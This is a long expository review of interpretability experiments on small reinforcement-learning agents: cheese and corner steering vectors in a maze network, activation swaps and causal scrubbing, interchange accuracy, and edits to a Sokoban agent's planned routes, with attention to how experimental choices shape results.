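The subtraction still gives the exact no-cheese value in much of the layer, because each cell depends only on a patch of the picture. If a cell's patch doesn't contain the cheese, the cheese vector is zero there. If the patch contains the cheese but neither the mouse nor its starting square, the mouse's position doesn't affect the cell, so the subtraction is exact there too. Errors can arise only in cells whose patch contains the cheese together with the mouse or the starting square. There may be many such cells, because the patches are wide halfway through the network.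 Even so, the edit is by construction close to deleting the cheese from the picture, which is a scene edit.

Mini and colleagues compared the mouse's behaviour under the edited network with its behaviour under the unedited network in the same maze with the cheese removed. The behaviour was the same in the mazes generated from seeds 0 and 12, but not in the maze from seed 7. Hiding the cheese is therefore a good approximation to the edit's effect but doesn't fully describe it.

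Cheese vectors also transfer between mazes, but only if the cheese is in nearly the same place. The vector from seed 0 made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, where the cheese is on the same square, but did nothing in seed 3. Mini and colleagues put the limit at about two squares, after looking at individual mazes. The layer represents 25 squares with 16 cells along each side, so two squares are about 1.3 cells. That is roughly the tolerance to expect from a signal tied to one place. A vector that reduced the mouse's attraction to cheese in general would have worked wherever the cheese was.

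Adding the cheese vector had no effect on cheese-seeking. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that the vector changes the network's ability to detect cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would signal that the place is empty, while adding it would only repeat a cheese signal the network already has. The channel 55 results fit this suggestion, because writing a cheese signal onto an empty square often attracts the mouse.

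A ceiling on the probabilities can't fully explain the null result. The unedited mouse passes up the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes with a decision square, so the probability of choosing the cheese often had room to rise. If the vector carried a desire for cheese, adding it should have changed the mouse's choice in some of those mazes.

In a follow-up post, Turner, a member of the same group, tried the method on the other maze networks that Langosco's group had trained. Subtracting the vector worked in all the networks that ever went out of their way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the one trained with cheese in the top-right 2×2 region. In the 14×14 network, the edited mouse weakly avoided the cheese. The edit therefore did more than hide the cheese, which would have made the mouse indifferent to it. Turner suggests that the vector may have been too strong for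 that network.

### The top-right vector

Turner also made a vector that draws the mouse to the top-right corner. It comes from two versions of a maze, the original and one with an extra corridor that leads to the extreme top right. The mouse is on its starting square in both, and the cheese stays where it is. The vector is the activations for the version with the corridor minus those for the original. (The main text of the paper by Mini and colleagues prints a formula with the subtraction the other way round, but its appendix agrees with Turner.)

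Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the top-right corner across 100 mazes, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the "priority" of going to the corner and that the vector raises it. If so, subtracting the vector should lower that priority, at least in the many mazes where the mouse normally heads for the corner. Turner writes that he does not know why subtraction did not reduce the probability.

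The vector may work by making the later layers respond to a corridor that isn't there. Turner built it from two mazes that differ only in their walls, so the same argument about patches applies. Adding it to the original maze gives most cells the values they would have if the corridor were open. Grietzer had already noticed that the mouse is more strongly attracted to the top right when such a path exists.

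This would also explain why both vectors work in only one direction. Subtracting the cheese vector in a maze with cheese gives the network roughly the activations it would have without the cheese, and adding the top-right vector in a maze with a closed corner gives it roughly the activations for an open one. The opposite edits would not match any possible maze, because the cheese is already present and the corridor is already absent. A researcher could test this by subtracting the top-right vector in the version of the maze that has the corridor. If the explanation is right, subtracting the vector there should weaken the attraction to the corner, and adding it should do little.

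Other results also fit a signal tied to a place in the picture:

- In seed 0, half the vector had a minor effect and the full vector a strong one, but five times the vector changed little more. At twenty times, the policy broke down. A signal that is either present or absent would level off in this way.
- A vector from a small maze (seed 1) drew the mouse to the middle of a large one (seed 60). A small maze doesn't fill the picture, so its top-right corner lies nearer the centre than a large maze's does. A desire to reach the top right would have led to the large maze's own corner.
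- The effects of the cheese and top-right vectors roughly add up when a researcher applies both. This is unsurprising if one mainly alters the cells around the cheese and the other the cells around the corner.

One transfer looks more like an action edit. In seed 28, the vector from seed 0 didn't bring the mouse all the way to the corner, and Turner describes its influence as "go up and then right". Changing the walls or starting the mouse above the corner's row would show whether the vector was pushing the mouse in fixed directions. The second test needs a vector from a smaller maze, whose corner lies lower in the picture, because no position in a maze is above its own top-right corner.

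### What "motivation" means for these vectors

Turner calls the two vectors "motivational". Motivation ordinarily comes in degrees, and whatever can lower it should be able to raise it. Suppose the probability of choosing the cheese is σ(*m* + *b*), where *m* is the strength of the mouse's attraction to cheese and *b* covers everything else. Adding a fixed amount to *m* would raise the probability and subtracting the same amount would lower it, except where the probability is already close to 0 or 1, but neither vector behaves like a change in *m*.

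Some part of the network must still make the mouse approach the cheese it detects. The vectors seem to change the input to that part, and these experiments give little reason to think they alter the part itself.

A reader of the 2023 blog post raised this point about channel 55, asking Mini and colleagues why they called it part of the agent's motivation when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. They replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a target, where the target normally tracks the cheese. By that definition, an edit changes the agent's motivation if it changes where the agent "thinks" the cheese is. They also argued that any motivation must consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation individually.

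The distinction is still useful, even though that last point is right. Someone who knows that an edit moves the represented cheese can predict that it will fail if the cheese lies elsewhere, as the transfer tests found, while someone who thinks it weakens the desire for cheese will expect it to keep working. The reader also objected that editing beliefs would not reliably control a more capable agent, whose plans might depend on those beliefs in complicated ways. The researchers agreed, and said they were more interested in how learned motivations are structured.

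### The most effective edits in Sokoban

Control over behaviour is not enough to locate a goal. In the 2025 channel edits by Taufeeque and colleagues, which covered 10,000 transitions, the channels with the most control over the Sokoban agent's behaviour were those that hold its next move.

| Channels edited | Number of channels | Success (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pooled next action | 4 | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
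| Grid next action | 4 | 98.9 ± 0.4 |
| Box movement | 20 | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Agent movement | 10 | 53.2 ± 2.1 |

The success rates are highest for the channels at the end of a chain. The agent-movement channels copy the planned pushes from the box-movement channels and add the agent's walk to each box. The grid next-action channels then select the move planned for the agent's current square. The pooled next-action channels spread that move across the whole grid, where the last layers use it to choose the action.

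By editing these channels at every step, a researcher could lead the agent almost anywhere. If the 99.7% rate held for any move the researcher chose and each step were independent, the agent would stay on a chosen twenty-move route 0.997²⁰ ≈ 94% of the time. The researcher would have to supply the entire route, though, because the edits contain no goal or plan. If a wall appeared on the route, the same sequence of edits would send the agent into it.

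A change to the next action alone can't explain the results of the route edits by Bush and colleagues. They stop adding the direction vector once the agent or box has set off along the long route, but the agent makes the remaining moves and still solves the level. In the examples they show, the plan decoded after four steps also follows the new route.

However, the edit might work partly by changing the perceived scene. The "never" vectors stay on the short route throughout, and the network may respond as if something blocked those squares. A separate probe for walls could test whether the edit changes the layout the network represents. Under either explanation, the edit changes the route, but the boxes still have to reach the same targets.

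Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network also has something like a goal of its own. Targets add positive activation to the paths that lead to them, obstacles add negative activation, and the strongest path suppresses the others. They liken these activations to a learned value function, which estimates how good each move is. This learned value differs from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 points for each step, because the activations don't count a path's length. The network tends to choose short paths because they connect boxes to targets sooner. If this account is right, the preference for targets lies in the weights that build the plan, so editing one plan's activations would leave the preference unchanged.

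### Direction channels in the maze network

The maze network also has channels that represent moves. In 2023, another researcher compared its activations in two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer differed strongly between them. Its activations added up to about 35 when the mouse had to go up, and to between 1 and 10 for other directions. Other channels seemed to represent right, left or down, and a few seemed to represent two directions at once.

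In mazes like those from training, such a channel could mean either "the cheese is this way" or "go this way". Placing the cheese outside its training region makes it possible to tell which. The researcher took mazes in which channel 73, the one for "right", had a total above 30 at the decision square. With cheese in the training region, the path to it led right in 98% of these mazes, and the mouse's most likely move was also to the right in 98%. With cheese elsewhere, the path to it led right in only 33%, but the most likely move was still to the right in 98%. The channel therefore follows the move, whether that move leads to the cheese or to the corner.

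An edit that changes the next action can easily look like a change of goal. When the researcher set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the share in which the mouse found the cheese rose from 40% to 52%. The edit removed a push upwards, which helps because the mouse starts in the bottom left and seldom needs to go up to reach the cheese. The increase is therefore not evidence that the edit strengthened the cheese goal. With the cheese at the top of the maze, the same edit should make the mouse find it less often.

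The mouse's moves don't depend only on these channels. When the researcher zeroed the 16 that had seemed most important in the original pair of mazes, many action probabilities changed, but the mouse would still have reached the cheese.

### Places and objects in Heist

In a Heist version of the object-swap test, the keys and the gem were shuffled among the arms of the cross-shaped maze, and the agent still avoided the zeroed arms. If the edit had removed the agent's interest in the blue key, the agent would have avoided the key in its new arm. The edit therefore acted on locations rather than object identity.

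This result was almost inevitable given how the network represents objects. In another experiment, the researchers replayed the same walk along a T-shaped maze with each of the four objects in turn at the end. The same channels responded to all four, at different levels. Their averages rose and fell almost in parallel over the walk, with mean correlations of 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a. Setting a region to zero erases these differences in level along with everything else there. The shuffling test therefore shows what this edit does, but the network may still have a separate signal for its target object.

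The constant shift that sent the agent to the green key is a better candidate for a goal edit, because adding the same number at every position can't mark a particular one. But if the shift imitates a later stage of the game, as the researchers suggest, it changed the represented scene without changing how the agent ranks the objects.

Where the agent goes after the green key could help distinguish the two explanations. If it still treats the blue key as collected, it should go to the red key next. If the shift only made the green key more attractive, it should go back for the blue key.

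### When the scene and the goal may be one variable

A more basic objection is that the maze network may use one variable for both where the cheese seems to be and where the mouse is going. Only cheese earned a reward in training, so the network didn't need a goal *k* to select among kinds of object. It could have learned a rule *a* = *F*(walls, mouse, *t*), with *t* always set to the cheese's position. Editing *t* would then change both the perceived scene and the goal.

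If the network worked this way, none of the four tests could distinguish between the two explanations. Both predict the same behaviour when the start moves or a wall appears, and both predict that the effect ends with the edit if the network has no memory. The swap test needs a second kind of object that the agent might seek.

The objection is weaker for the network that Mini and colleagues studied, because its mouse also goes to the corner. The mouse sometimes ignores a location written into the cheese channels, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. If the channels held the mouse's destination, the edit should reliably bring it to that location. The channels therefore seem to represent where the cheese is, and a later part of the network seems to determine whether the mouse goes there. Recording the channels in many mazes where the unedited mouse heads for the corner would test this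 directly. If they still mark the cheese, they don't represent the destination.

To separate the two explanations properly, a researcher needs an environment in which the goal can change while the objects stay where they are. For example, each maze could contain both cheese and a star, with a coloured light that shows which one earns the reward. If the light and the positions vary independently in training, the researcher can compute a goal vector by keeping the layout fixed and subtracting the activations under the cheese colour from those under the star colour. The difference in activations between two layouts under the same colour gives a separate scene vector. Adding a goal vector from one layout should still send the mouse to the star after the star has moved. Researchers can't compute such a vector in the original maze, because nothing in the picture changes the goal without also changing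 the scene.

Having many objects in an environment is not enough to separate the goal from the perceived scene. In Heist, the keys still in the picture largely determine the current target, so the goal and the scene change together. Craftax gives the agent more to choose from, and there *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* had more success editing weights than activations. It trained copies of the agent further on narrower rewards, such as one for hunting cows, and moved some of the changed weights into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of about 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. The post interprets this as strengthening reflexes tied to particular goals, and found no general setting that a researcher could change to give the agent any chosen goal.

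*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a network that predicts where another agent will go, using separate channels for that agent's beliefs and desires. One edit changes only the desire, and another changes only the belief, so that the agent's expected destination appears closed and others of the same category appear open. To check the predictions, the researchers put a simulated agent into the same edited state and compare the goal it chooses with the one the network predicted. The network doesn't act, and its designers built in the division between beliefs and desires, so the result isn't evidence that a maze agent would learn that division by itself.

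When an agent acts, a researcher can compare its moves with the scene decoded from its activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does this without edits. It decodes a map of the grid from the language model's activations and judges whether the model's moves make sense on that map, since an agent with a wrong map can miss its goal while still pursuing it. If an edit to a maze agent moved the cheese on the decoded map, that would suggest the edit changed the perceived scene. If the map stayed the same and the mouse went efficiently to the star, the edit would more likely have changed the goal.

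The coloured light is part of the picture, so the goal vector might still only change which colour the network perceives. The researcher can test this by giving the agent a memory and showing the light only on the first step. The agent then has to remember its goal, but it can see where the objects are in each new picture. If a single edit after the light has gone out makes the mouse head for the star for the rest of the episode, wherever the star is, the edit has changed the agent's memory of what to seek.

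## Swapping activations between mazes to test a stated hypothesis

Mini and colleagues found the maze network's cheese channels by eye. While looking through the channels that the cheese vector affected, Grietzer noticed that channel 55 was positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere. The group then moved the cheese around in a maze editor and watched the layer's other channels. In eleven of the layer's 128 channels (7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113), the positive activations visibly moved with the cheese.

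A search by eye has no cut-off, so another researcher might have picked nine channels or fifteen. It also can't show that a channel depends only on the cheese, because a channel that responded to walls as well would still follow the cheese around. Mini and colleagues therefore stated a hypothesis that they could test: the eleven channels depend on the cheese's position in the picture and on nothing else. It leads to two predictions about replacing these channels with their values from another maze:

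- If the cheese is in the same position in both mazes, the mouse's behaviour should not change.
- If the cheese is in a different position in the other maze, the mouse should act as if its own cheese were there.

The second prediction also assumes that the cheese information in the other 117 channels is too weak to override the swap.

### How a swap works

Call the maze in which the mouse acts the target, and the maze that supplies the activations the donor. In their 2023 blog post, Mini and colleagues describe the following steps:

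1. Generate a donor maze with random walls, and put its cheese either on the same square as in the target or somewhere else.
2. Run the network once on the donor and store the eleven channels, which hold 11 × 256 = 2,816 activations.
3. Run the network on the target up to the same layer, then overwrite the eleven channels with the stored values.
4. Run the remaining layers and compare the action probabilities with those of the unedited network. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the mouse on every free square of the target.

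The stored values come from a single run, so they may also reflect where the mouse stood in the donor maze. A same-position swap therefore tests whether the channels' effect depends on either the mouse's position or the walls.

The idea comes from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the AI safety group Redwood Research. Any hypothesis about how a network works implies that some activations are interchangeable. Causal scrubbing swaps those activations at random and measures how much of the network's performance remains. Redwood Research prefers this to setting activations to zero because the hypothesis implies only that certain information doesn't matter, not that the network could work without the component. Swapped values occur in real runs, but combining them with the rest of the layer can still push the network outside its normal range.

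A causal-scrubbing score depends on how specific the hypothesis is. Redwood Research tested three claims about a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. Swaps based on two of the claims preserved 88% of the network's performance, but swaps based on all three preserved 72%, because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps. A hypothesis that the cheese channels depend on the cheese and the nearby walls would allow swaps only between mazes that match in both, so it would be harder to refute. One of the method's creators later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret these percentages.

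Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should preserve behaviour, which in the maze are same-position swaps. Swapping a channel that the network ignores would also leave behaviour unchanged, so different-position swaps are needed to show that the channels affect behaviour.

### Two hundred decision squares

In the larger of the two 2023 tests, Mini and colleagues examined 200 mazes at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The most likely action there changed in 40% of different-position swaps and 11% of same-position swaps. If each maze contributed one swap of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the 29-point gap is about 21 to 37 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

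The 11% is inconsistent with the strict form of the hypothesis, which predicts no changes. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also weakly affect behaviour through something other than the cheese's position. Some of the 11% may come from very small shifts in probability, because the two most likely moves at a decision square can be almost tied. A shift from 0.46 against 0.44 to 0.44 against 0.46 counts as a change, but a much larger shift from 0.90 against 0.05 to 0.55 against 0.40 does not.

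The paper does not report the same measure for other channels, so we don't know how often swapping eleven other channels would change the most likely action. The gap between 40% and 11% is still good evidence that the cheese's position in the donor maze matters, since both kinds of swap replace the same channels with activations from a maze with different walls.

### An action that changes may not change as predicted

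The 40% includes every change of action, whether or not the new action leads towards the donor's cheese. *Interchange accuracy* is a stricter measure. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines it as the proportion of swaps after which the network and a proposed algorithm give the same output. In the maze, the algorithm would receive the target's walls and the donor's cheese position:

interchange accuracy = (swaps after which the mouse makes the predicted move) / (all swaps).

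Suppose a mouse stands at a fork with three squares on the left branch and three on the right, and the cheese can be on any of the six. There are 6 × 5 = 30 ways to choose different cheese squares for the target and donor mazes. In 12 of them, both squares are on the same branch, so a mouse that seeks cheese should make the same move after the swap as before it. In the other 18, it should switch branches.

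| Response to the swap | Action changed (%) | Interchange accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Heads for the donor's cheese | 60 | 100 |
| Ignores the swap | 0 | 40 |
| Always switches branch | 100 | 60 |
| Turns back if the donor's cheese is on the other branch | 60 | 40 |

A mouse that responds perfectly changes its action in only 60% of swaps, so a rate of 100% would be evidence against the hypothesis. The mouse that turns back changes its action just as often as the perfect one, but its interchange accuracy is no better than that of a mouse that ignores the swap.

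In the real mazes, the unedited mouse often prefers the corner, so "always go to the cheese" is the wrong algorithm to compare with. A better prediction is the move the unedited network makes when the researcher moves the real cheese in the target maze to the donor's square. Mini and colleagues don't report how often moving the cheese this way would have changed the action in the 200 mazes. If it would have done so in 60% of them, the observed change in 40% would be compatible with an interchange accuracy anywhere from 0% (if the action changed only in mazes where it should have stayed the same) to 80% (if every observed change was correct).

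Their pictures of individual mazes give some idea of where the mouse went. When the donor's cheese was near the top-right corner, the mouse headed there. When the donor's cheese was in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. This is consistent with the hypothesis, since the mouse often ignores real cheese that is far from the top right. But the mouse would also go to the top right if the swap had merely erased the original cheese signal. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs mazes in which real cheese at the donor's square attracts the mouse.

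A single accuracy figure would hide this difference between regions. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that an overall score doesn't show which inputs a hypothesis explains badly, and proposes looking for subsets of inputs on which every swap works as predicted. For the maze network, a first step would be to report accuracy separately by the region containing the donor's cheese.

Accuracy also depends on how close the swapped activations are to the output. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compared GPT-2 with a version trained further to concentrate one skill, supplying the right name in a sentence, in fewer components. Swapping the parts that feed the answer directly gave an accuracy of 0.995 in both models. Swapping an earlier step gave 0.930 in the retrained model and 0.645 in the original. As with the next-action channels in Sokoban, success just before the output is weak evidence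 about the earlier computation. The cheese channels are about halfway through the maze network, so a high score there would be stronger evidence.

### Thirty mazes and a control

In the second test, Mini and colleagues measured how much the swaps changed the action probabilities in 30 mazes, averaged over every free square. As a control, they also swapped eleven channels chosen at random from the other 117.

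| Channels swapped | Same position (%) | Different position (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88 | 1.26 | 0.38 |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.06 |

The blog post labels the third column "different cheese location", while the paper labels it "random", meaning that the donor could be any maze. The difference hardly matters, because a random donor will rarely have its cheese on the same square.

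For the cheese channels, changing the donor's cheese position added 0.38 points to the effect. For the random channels it added −0.06 points. The difference between these differences is

(1.26 − 0.88) − (0.54 − 0.60) = 0.38 − (−0.06) = 0.44 points.

This difference estimates how much more the cheese's position matters in the eleven channels than in eleven others. The subtraction removes the average effect of bringing in new walls, provided this effect is the same wherever the donor's cheese is.

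The 0.44-point contrast has the sign the hypothesis predicts, but neither the paper nor the blog post gives error bars. For the contrast to be at least two standard errors from zero, its standard error must be at most 0.22. The per-maze contrasts would then need a standard deviation of at most 0.22 × √30 ≈ 1.2 points across the 30 mazes.

Whether it was that small can't be determined from the published averages. In the blog post's illustrations, swapping the eleven channels changed the probabilities by 0.2% in a same-position swap and by 1.3% in a different-position swap. That gap of 1.1 points is about 2.5 times the average gap of 0.44 points, so results probably varied a lot from maze to maze. The average gap alone is weak evidence for the hypothesis, and the results from the 200 decision squares are stronger evidence.

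The same-position figure is a bigger problem for the hypothesis than the small contrast. Under the hypothesis it should be zero for the cheese channels, but it is 0.88%, higher than the 0.60% for channels the hypothesis doesn't cover. It is also 70% of the different-position figure, compared with only 28% at the decision squares.

### How the researchers explain the weak result

Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely right. They suggest they probably selected channels that influence the actions unusually strongly. As evidence, they compare channel 55 with the randomly chosen channel 52. Swapping channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the same cheese position and 0.31% with a different one. For channel 52, both figures were 0.06%.

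This could explain why the cheese channels had a larger effect than the random ones even in same-position swaps. If the later layers respond strongly to a channel, any trace of the walls in it will also have a large effect. Dividing the different-position figure by the same-position figure partly corrects for a channel's overall influence. The ratio is 1.7 for channel 55, 1.4 for all eleven cheese channels, 1.0 for channel 52 and 0.9 for the random channels. These ratios also lack error bars, but they fit the idea that the cheese channels carry both cheese information and something else, so they don't support the claim that the channels depend only on the cheese.

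The researchers also point out that the average can be the same for many tiny changes as for a few large ones. Suppose a maze has 100 free squares. Shifting 60 percentage points of probability between moves at a single fork gives an average change of 0.6 percentage points, and so does shifting 0.6 points on every square. The shift at the fork could send the mouse to a different part of the maze, while the small shifts would hardly be noticeable. This may be why the cheese's position mattered more at the decision squares than in the average over all squares. A reader of the blog post suggested using the mouse's long-run distribution over squares instead, which would give more weight to changes that affect where the mouse ends up.

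The average also doesn't show whether the probabilities moved towards the donor's cheese or away from it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) deals with a similar problem in robots with memory. It replaces a stored record with one that contains either the same relevant fact or a different one, much like the two kinds of cheese swap. It then reports both the net change in successes and the share of outcomes that flipped, because gains and losses can cancel out in the net change. In the maze, the total change in probability is like the share of flips, and the researcher would also report the net shift towards the donor's cheese.

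For the 30-maze test, the blog post describes a single donor maze for all eleven channels, but the paper's procedure generates another maze "for each channel". With eleven separate donors, a different-position swap would mark up to eleven cheese positions, and the hypothesis would not clearly predict where the mouse should go. Both publications report the same results, so one description is probably loosely worded, but anyone repeating the experiment should use a single donor.

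### Traces of the other maze

The network's design makes the strict hypothesis unlikely. Cells whose patch of the picture doesn't contain the cheese can't depend on it, so any variation in them between mazes must come from the walls, the mouse or the edge of the maze. A swap replaces their values too. Mini and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in channel 55's negative values away from the cheese, and they took the small effect of same-position swaps as evidence that these values hardly matter.

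A researcher can reduce the wall problem by using the target maze as the donor, moving only the cheese and keeping the mouse on the same square in both runs. The swapped channels then contain the right walls, and every difference in them comes from the cheese. A second swap, from a donor maze with different walls and the cheese in its original place, would measure the effect of the wall traces separately. The researcher could also swap only the cells around the cheese's old and new positions. If this redirects the mouse as effectively as swapping whole channels, the distant cells are unnecessary.

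In all these designs, the other 117 channels may still encode the original cheese position and keep the mouse from heading to the donor's. Swapping progressively larger sets of channels would test this. If the mouse heads to the donor's position more often as the set grows, the eleven channels were not the only ones carrying cheese position.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

More than one explanation of a network can have perfect interchange accuracy. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They wrote down two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange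 accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

They also searched in the other direction, for parts of the network that could compute XOR alone, and found 85. These had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates. In a larger set of experiments, they increased the hidden layers from two units to five, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks.

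Méloux and colleagues consider choosing the simplest explanation but doubt that this would settle the matter, because an explanation with one extra unit is not obviously wrong. They also note that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the network, but that is little help to someone who wants to locate a goal in the network. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't by itself establish where the network represents each variable.

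The eleven channels in the maze network might mark cheese, or they might mark any small yellow patch. If cheese is the only yellow thing in every maze, both explanations predict the same result for every swap, however many mazes the researcher tests. Redwood Research lists this among the limits of causal scrubbing, which can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. The researcher can address this by writing down the rival explanations and building mazes for which they predict different results, for example by adding a yellow object that isn't cheese. Activations from a donor maze that contains this object but no cheese should draw the mouse to the object's location if the channels mark yellow patches, but not if they mark cheese.

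### When the mapping does the work

Mini and colleagues swapped whole channels, but a variable may also be spread across many activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search for this case. The method transforms the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between two runs, and transforms the result back. Training adjusts the transformation until the swaps have the effects the hypothesis predicts, while the network itself stays fixed. The original method allows only linear transformations that preserve distances, such as rotations.

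If the transformation can take any form, the test is uninformative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost any algorithm can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that every layer preserves all the information in the input and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output. A sufficiently flexible transformation could read the walls and the cheese's position from the activations, work out the move that the algorithm requires, and write in activations that lead to that move. Interchange accuracy would then be perfect whether or not the network uses the algorithm, because the transformation would have done the computation.

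Sutter and colleagues also show that this can happen in practice. With non-linear transformations, they reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a small network with random weights. On a task of choosing the right name in a sentence, they reached 100% on language models with random weights, although these models couldn't do the task. Linear transformations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

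The maze experiments avoid this problem because they involve no fitted transformation. Swapping whole channels is close to the most restrictive option Sutter and colleagues consider, which leaves the activations untransformed. Researchers still have to choose which channels to swap, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose eleven from 128. Searching those sets for the one with the best swap results could easily produce a match by chance. Mini and colleagues instead chose channels whose activations visibly tracked the cheese's position, so the swap results tested their choice.

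Requiring a fitted transformation to be linear helps but isn't enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that linear transformations can combine a direction that only distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated one that steers the output. They call the result a parasite feature and found examples in language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Unlike the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described, the steering direction can be one the network uses in ordinary runs. In a maze agent, a fitted direction might combine an unused trace of the cheese with the signal that draws the mouse to the corner. Swapping activations along that direction would make the mouse appear to follow the cheese.

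A further safeguard is to test the transformation on data that differ from the fitting data in whatever feature it might have memorised. In the 2025 study, interchange accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested on names they had not used for fitting. In the maze, the researcher can fit the transformation with the cheese on some squares and test it with the cheese on others. Changing only the walls would not reveal whether the transformation had memorised a response to each cheese position. As with probes, the researcher should also run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network and compare the results.

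## How the choice of mazes, levels and settings shapes the result

Suppose an edit does nothing, but the mouse ends up near the chosen square in 10% of mazes anyway. A researcher who tries ten edit strengths, each in a new maze, has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing at least one apparent success. A picture of that run would look the same as one of an edit that works. A control edit in that one maze would probably fail, which would seem to confirm the result.

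The researcher chooses which network to study, which mazes or levels to run, how strong to make the edit, what counts as success and which examples to show. These choices are unavoidable, but readers need to know whether the researcher made them before or after seeing the results.

### What the maze researchers disclosed

Mini and colleagues are unusually open about their choices. They studied one of Langosco's fifteen networks in detail, partly because it sometimes ignores the cheese. They set the strength of their best-known edit, +5.5 in channel 55, by hand on a single maze, which the game generates from the number 0 (its seed). The blog post about the network includes an animation of the mouse following the edited activation around. In the caption, the researchers say they picked the animation to look cool and that some places are harder to steer the mouse towards.

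They also tested the edit on mazes they had not hand-picked. They averaged their retargeting results over the first 100 seeds, which rules out dropping awkward mazes. Seed 0 is presumably among them, but a single maze can change the average by at most one percentage point.

For their broader statistics on the unedited mouse, they drew 10,000 random seeds and discarded mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, which left 5,239 runs. Of eleven candidate features, six predicted the mouse's choice better than always guessing "cheese". They kept the three whose coefficients never changed sign across 2,000 random splits of the data, then confirmed their conclusions on another 10,000 random mazes. This last check matters most because a feature that passed the earlier ones by luck would probably fail on new mazes.

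They also repeated the analysis on thirteen of the fifteen networks, with about 550 mazes for each. In all thirteen, the mouse was less likely to go to the cheese when it was more steps away or further from the corner. The coefficient for the third feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one. The network chosen for close study had the most negative value, −0.745. Mini and colleagues warn against reading much into the size of these coefficients, but if they had instead studied the network trained on an 11×11 or 12×12 region, they might not have reported that straight-line distance matters.

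Selected pictures don't mislead if the selection rule is clear. Bush and colleagues show the plans decoded from their Sokoban agent at eighteen moments, and state that they chose moments when the plan was complete in at least one layer. Readers can't tell from these pictures how often the agent has a complete plan, but they can see how plans go wrong in the other layers, where the agent's own path contained far more mistakes than the box routes.

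### Over 90% in one study, 7% in another

The choice of levels may explain an apparent contradiction between the two Sokoban groups. Bush and colleagues edited the agent's planned path and sent it along the longer of two routes in over 90% of cases, whichever layer they edited. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues edited similar information in their own agent and found an average effect of 7.1%. The experiments differ in at least eight ways:

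| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Hand-made, with two clear routes | Hard levels from a standard collection |
| Network | 250 million training steps, symbolic boards | 2 billion training steps, images |
| Label | How the agent enters a square | How the agent leaves a square |
| Squares edited | The whole short route and the start of the long one | The agent's current square |
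| Form of edit | Adds a fixed vector | Raises the probe's score to a tuned level |
| Timing | From the first move, then repeated | At individual steps of an episode |
| Requested change | A route that still solves the level | Another direction, good or bad |
| Success | The agent solves the level by the long route | The next action matches the edit |

The form of the edit is unlikely to explain the low figure. Taufeeque and colleagues say they needed their more precise method to see any effect on hard levels. They also searched for the best strength for each probe, while Bush and colleagues used the probe vectors at their original size for their main results. Both differences should have favoured the 2024 study.

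The success criterion can't explain much either. An agent that gets the same edit at every move has several chances to respond, but if each chance worked independently 7.1% of the time, it would need about 31 of them to reach 90%. On an 8×8 board, the agent will have passed the fork long before then. But this calculation ignores that repeated edits can build up in the network's memory.

Two small demonstrations suggest that the difference between the networks isn't the main reason. In the first, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one box next to a target and two equally good paths for the agent. Without intervention, the agent took three steps right, then turned back and went left. When they wrote directions along either path on the first step, the agent followed that path.

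The second comes from Taufeeque and colleagues' 2025 study of path channels, which used the same network. They built a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7, and wrote unfinished plans for both into the network's starting state. When both plans were two squares short, the network chose the longer route. When the longer plan was three squares short and the shorter plan two, it chose the shorter route. Editing the starting state can therefore steer this network towards a worse route, at least on a level made for the purpose.

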